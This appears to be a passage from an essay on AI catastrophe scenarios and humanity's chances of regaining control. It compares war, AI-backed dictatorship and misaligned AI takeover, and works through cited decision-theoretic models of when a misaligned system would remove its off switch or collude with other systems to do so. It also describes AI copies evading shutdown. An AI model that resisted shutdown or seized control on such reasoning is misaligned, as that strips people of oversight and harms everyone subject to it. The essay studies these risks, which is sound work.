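| | **Are people alive?** | **Do they have a lever?** | **Do they know they need it?** | **How long do they have?** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **War between factions** | Probably, unless the weapons can kill everyone. | Surviving governments can still command their AI systems. | Yes. | Until the next war. |
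| **AI-backed dictatorship** | Mostly. | The dictator, his inner circle or a foreign power may have one. | Usually, unless the regime controls what they believe. | Until the regime has made itself secure. |
| **Several misaligned systems** | For as long as the systems need or tolerate them. | They can offer or withhold whatever a system still wants from them. | Perhaps not for years. | Until machines can replace them or need their land. |
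| **One misaligned system** | For as long as the system needs or tolerates them. | They can withhold their work, but have no rival system to turn to. | Perhaps not for years. | Until machines can replace them or need their land. |

War has the widest range of outcomes. By 1945 bombing had destroyed much of Japan's industry and many of its cities, but within about ten years the country was producing more than before the war. The survivors still had their skills, and the United States, which had defeated them, helped them rebuild. A similar recovery could follow a war between obedient AI systems if enough people survived and the remaining governments could call off their weapons. The war could also end with an engineered disease that kills everyone, or with weapons that go on fighting after everyone who could recall them is dead.

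Misaligned systems are harder to recover from because they may work against the recovery. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes passive loss of control, where people delegate decisions until they can no longer follow them, from active loss, where systems circumvent or oppose oversight. The board that stopped meeting its automated chief executive lost control passively. Regaining control after an active loss is much harder if the systems also seek power.

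Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when a misaligned system would remove its off switch. Suppose the system gets a reward of 1 in every period that it keeps running. As in Thompson's model, a discount factor δ shows how much it cares about the future. In each period people have a chance p of shutting it down for good. If the system leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is

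1/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

If it takes control at once, it pays a cost C, misses the first period's reward, and is then safe for ever. That is worth

δ/(1 − δ) − C.

With δ = 0.99 and p = 1 percent, leaving the switch alone is worth about 50 periods of reward and taking control is worth 99 − C, where C is the loss from taking control. The system does better by taking control if C is below about 49. If people are ten times less likely to use the switch, that threshold falls to about 8, so the system has less reason to remove a switch that people rarely use. A system with δ = 0.9 has nothing to gain at p = 1 percent, even if C is zero. For a system that really cares about people or about obeying them, C is so high that taking control is never worthwhile.

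Saklakov also shows that people who know a system would gain from taking control should shut it down first, so peace is stable only if the system would be worse off fighting. Saklakov assumes in the model that a takeover always succeeds, which exaggerates the danger from weak systems.

Saklakov leaves the case of several AIs open, but the model can be extended slightly. Suppose six misaligned systems share one off switch. Each would gain 49 from its removal, but a system that removed it alone would lose 60 in doing so, so none would act alone. If they split that loss equally, each loses 10 and has a net gain of 39. Having several systems therefore protects the switch only if they can't agree on how to share the loss. Their ability to make agreements was also the main reason to doubt that people could play them off against each other.

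Once misaligned systems have taken control, people have few ways to regain it. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backup copies that people can destroy them all only by shutting down the internet or wrecking every computer. That would be desperate in 2026 and probably suicidal in a world where AI runs the water supply. People under several misaligned systems might find a milder ruler, which would improve their lives but wouldn't put them back in charge.

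People under one misaligned system don't even have that, and nothing on Earth would force the system to change. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill's earlier work, the economist Robin Hanson notes that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the word "forever", though few people would find it reassuring.

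### Whether people can try again

In January 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued more hopefully that if many AIs have roughly equal power, a badly aligned one needn't be a disaster, because developers can learn from it and do better with the next, whereas an AI that is going to control everything has to be aligned correctly the first time. Later systems will probably be more capable too, so they will soon overtake the failed one.

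Recent history gives this some support. Millidge thinks that alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed if they had tried to write down a method for aligning GPT-4 without seeing a system like it. Almost nobody had predicted that AI would take this form. After a few years of trial and error on earlier language models, developers had methods that worked fairly well.

The argument depends on three conditions. The AIs must be roughly equal, so that no failed system can overpower the rest before anyone corrects it. Attack must not be much easier than defence, or one rogue AI could do immense damage. And enough of the other AIs must be aligned that together they can contain the rogue and shut it down, much as a mostly law-abiding society copes with its criminals.

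Repeated attempts help more if people can survive the failed ones. Suppose developers make up to four attempts and learn from each, so that their chances of success on successive attempts are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent.

| **Share of failures that nobody can correct** | **Chance that an attempt succeeds in time** |
|---|---|
| None | 70 percent |
| One in five | 49 percent |
| Half | 27 percent |
| All | 10 percent |

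In the last row, only the first attempt counts, as in a world where the first AI takes over. Even if half of all failures cannot be corrected, the chance of success is more than twice the chance in that row.

But later attempts are possible only while people still have authority over the technology. Millidge's argument assumes that people are still building AIs, noticing what went wrong and deciding what to change. Carlsmith makes the same assumption when he describes how society might respond to AI systems that steal money or seize infrastructure. Companies would recall products, and governments would pass laws and perhaps agree on bans. He cites two technologies over which people also had authority: they have held back from human cloning, and countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents.

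If none of the six systems obeys its government, people can't count on any of this. The systems build their own successors and correct any that fail to serve them. They may make hundreds of attempts at alignment, each better than the last, but they will be trying to align new AIs with the old ones. Millidge's argument therefore supports a world of human-directed systems, or a mixed world where the human-directed ones are strong enough to contain the rest. It gives little reason to prefer six misaligned systems to one.

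Even while people are in charge, they may get fewer independent attempts than there are systems, because similar models may share the same faults. Chin and colleagues note that by late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 percent of the language models that businesses pay to build into their software. They suggest copying a rule from banking, where regulators demand larger reserves from banks whose failure would do more damage. Regulators keep the strictest category empty to deter any bank from growing into it.

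Millidge himself worries that competition will erode alignment. If that happens faster than developers learn, each attempt could be less likely to succeed than the last.

### How a human regime could become permanent

Dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died or his helpers stopped obeying. In 1969 General Franco, who had ruled Spain for three decades, named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor and assured the country that everything was "tied up, and well tied up". Within about three years of Franco's death in 1975, the new king and reformers from inside the regime had given Spain free elections and a democratic constitution.

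Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AGI could prevent this kind of ending. A ruler could leave behind an AI with a far more detailed record of his wishes than any written constitution, and it could apply them to cases he had never considered. Digital copying would keep that record from degrading. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted before the next check, and the regime keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance of an error is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. With five copies it is about 0.001 percent. If the copies are in different parts of the world, no local disaster can destroy them all.

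The AI's goals might still drift as it learned about a changing world. For important decisions, the regime could therefore restart the original version, brief several copies of it in different ways, and follow the majority. The equivalent in Spain would have been asking the Franco of 1969 whether to hold elections in 1977. The regime could also reset its other AIs frequently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a regime that saves one perfectly loyal model and continually replaces its AI workforce with fresh copies of it.

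Such a regime wouldn't depend on human soldiers or officials, and it could afford to watch everyone. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, so one AI guard watching one citizen around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the guard would cost about $2,400 a year after two decades.

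Surveillance may not even be necessary. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that future rulers could choose the preferences of the AIs they create, and perhaps those of their citizens' children. The population would then support the regime sincerely, so nobody would see a loss or try to reverse it.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are most confident about preserving information and least confident about aligning the AI and keeping it aligned. But a regime with no serious rivals has an easier alignment problem than today's companies do, because it can make do with roughly human-level AI and use slow, expensive methods.

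An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer if people didn't age, because coups, revolts and wars would have removed most of them. A dictator who doesn't age is therefore less worrying than one whose army can't refuse orders.

Foreign rivals are the remaining danger to such a regime. Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich lasted twelve years because other states destroyed it. But *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that a country could make its regime permanent without ruling the world, if defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way. Each of the six states could then keep its government for ever, whether good or bad. Millidge's argument depends on defence being strong enough to contain a rogue AI, but a very strong defence would also protect a dictator from anyone who wanted to free his people.

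The regime doesn't have to be perfectly secure at first. A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then for another 40, and so on, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If it has a 90 percent chance of surviving each of these terms, it has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten of them, which together last more than 10,000 years. To last indefinitely, its chance of survival would have to rise from one term to the next.

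A democracy could use the same methods to protect itself. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want institutions that can resist every pressure except a vote or a change in people's considered moral views. Some permanence may even be necessary to keep a worse system from becoming permanent. But human direction doesn't guarantee that a loss can be reversed. A dictator who changes his mind can free his people as long as his AI still follows his latest orders. If he has already told it to ignore any order to free them, even he can't do so.

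### A small model of recovery

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. Suppose people at large have already lost control. Each year there is a chance r that they regain it and a chance q that the loss becomes final, through extinction or a regime that nobody can remove. Otherwise nothing changes. If R is the chance that they eventually recover, then

R = r + (1 − r − q)R,

because they either recover this year or start next year in the same position. Solving for R gives

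R = r/(r + q).

The following rates are invented. If r is 4 percent and q is 2 percent in a world where human rulers direct the AI systems, people have a 4/6, or 67 percent, chance of recovery. If r is 0.5 percent and q is 5 percent in a world of several misaligned systems, the chance is 0.5/5.5, or 9 percent. The matter takes a similar time to settle in both worlds, averaging 17 years in the first and 18 in the second.

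The human-directed world may also turn into the misaligned one, as companies and governments gradually give up control of their systems. If the chance of this is 3 percent a year, then

R = (4 + 3 × 0.091)/9,

or about 47 percent. In a third of cases, the AI systems escape direction before people either recover or lose for good, and people then have only the 9 percent chance. At 10 percent a year the result is 31 percent. People who live under a human tyrant therefore have a strong interest in whether the tyrant keeps control of his machines, even if they hate what he does with them.

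However fast the human-directed world turns into the misaligned one, R never falls below 9 percent, because the worst that can happen is that people end up in the misaligned world. Drift can make the two worlds almost equally bad, but it can't reverse their ranking. That depends on the ratio of r to q, which is 2 in the human-directed world and 0.1 in the misaligned one. If only one of the four rates changed, it would have to change this much for the misaligned world to offer the better chance:

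| **Rate** | **Assumed value** | **Value that reverses the ranking** |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery under human direction | 4 percent | Below 0.2 percent |
| Final loss under human direction | 2 percent | Above 40 percent |
| Recovery under misaligned systems | 0.5 percent | Above 10 percent |
| Final loss under misaligned systems | 5 percent | Below 0.25 percent |

Two of these are hard to believe. A 40 percent yearly chance of final loss would mean a world on the edge of destruction, and it is difficult to see how people could have a 10 percent chance each year of taking power back from several superintelligences. The other two are more plausible. If Finnveden and colleagues are right about what AGI makes possible, a dictatorship could push the yearly chance of recovery well below 0.2 percent. Misaligned systems that needed neither people nor their land might leave them alone for centuries.

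The rates could also change over time. Suppose a human regime starts with the assumed rates but makes itself secure after ten years, so that the chance of recovery falls from 4 percent to 0.2 percent a year. Without drift towards misaligned AI, people's overall chance of recovery drops from 67 to 36 percent, and most of the remaining 36 percent comes from the first ten years. Resistance is therefore worth much more early on, when people may still be hoping the regime will collapse by itself.

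Recovery may not last, either. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates civilisations that grow, collapse, lie dormant and recover, sometimes several times. If people lose control three times and have a 67 percent chance of recovering each time, their chance of recovering all three times is about 30 percent. A world of rival states that fights a ruinous war every century would need a much better than 67 percent chance of recovering from each war to survive for long.

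The model also treats r and q as separate, although rivalry between states affects both. A foreign army may overthrow a dictator, but the war may also kill everyone. If rivalry doubled both rates, the chance of recovery would stay the same, but the outcome would come sooner. Finally, the model treats all final losses as equally bad, but most people would rather live under a permanent dictatorship than die, unless the dictator was very cruel.
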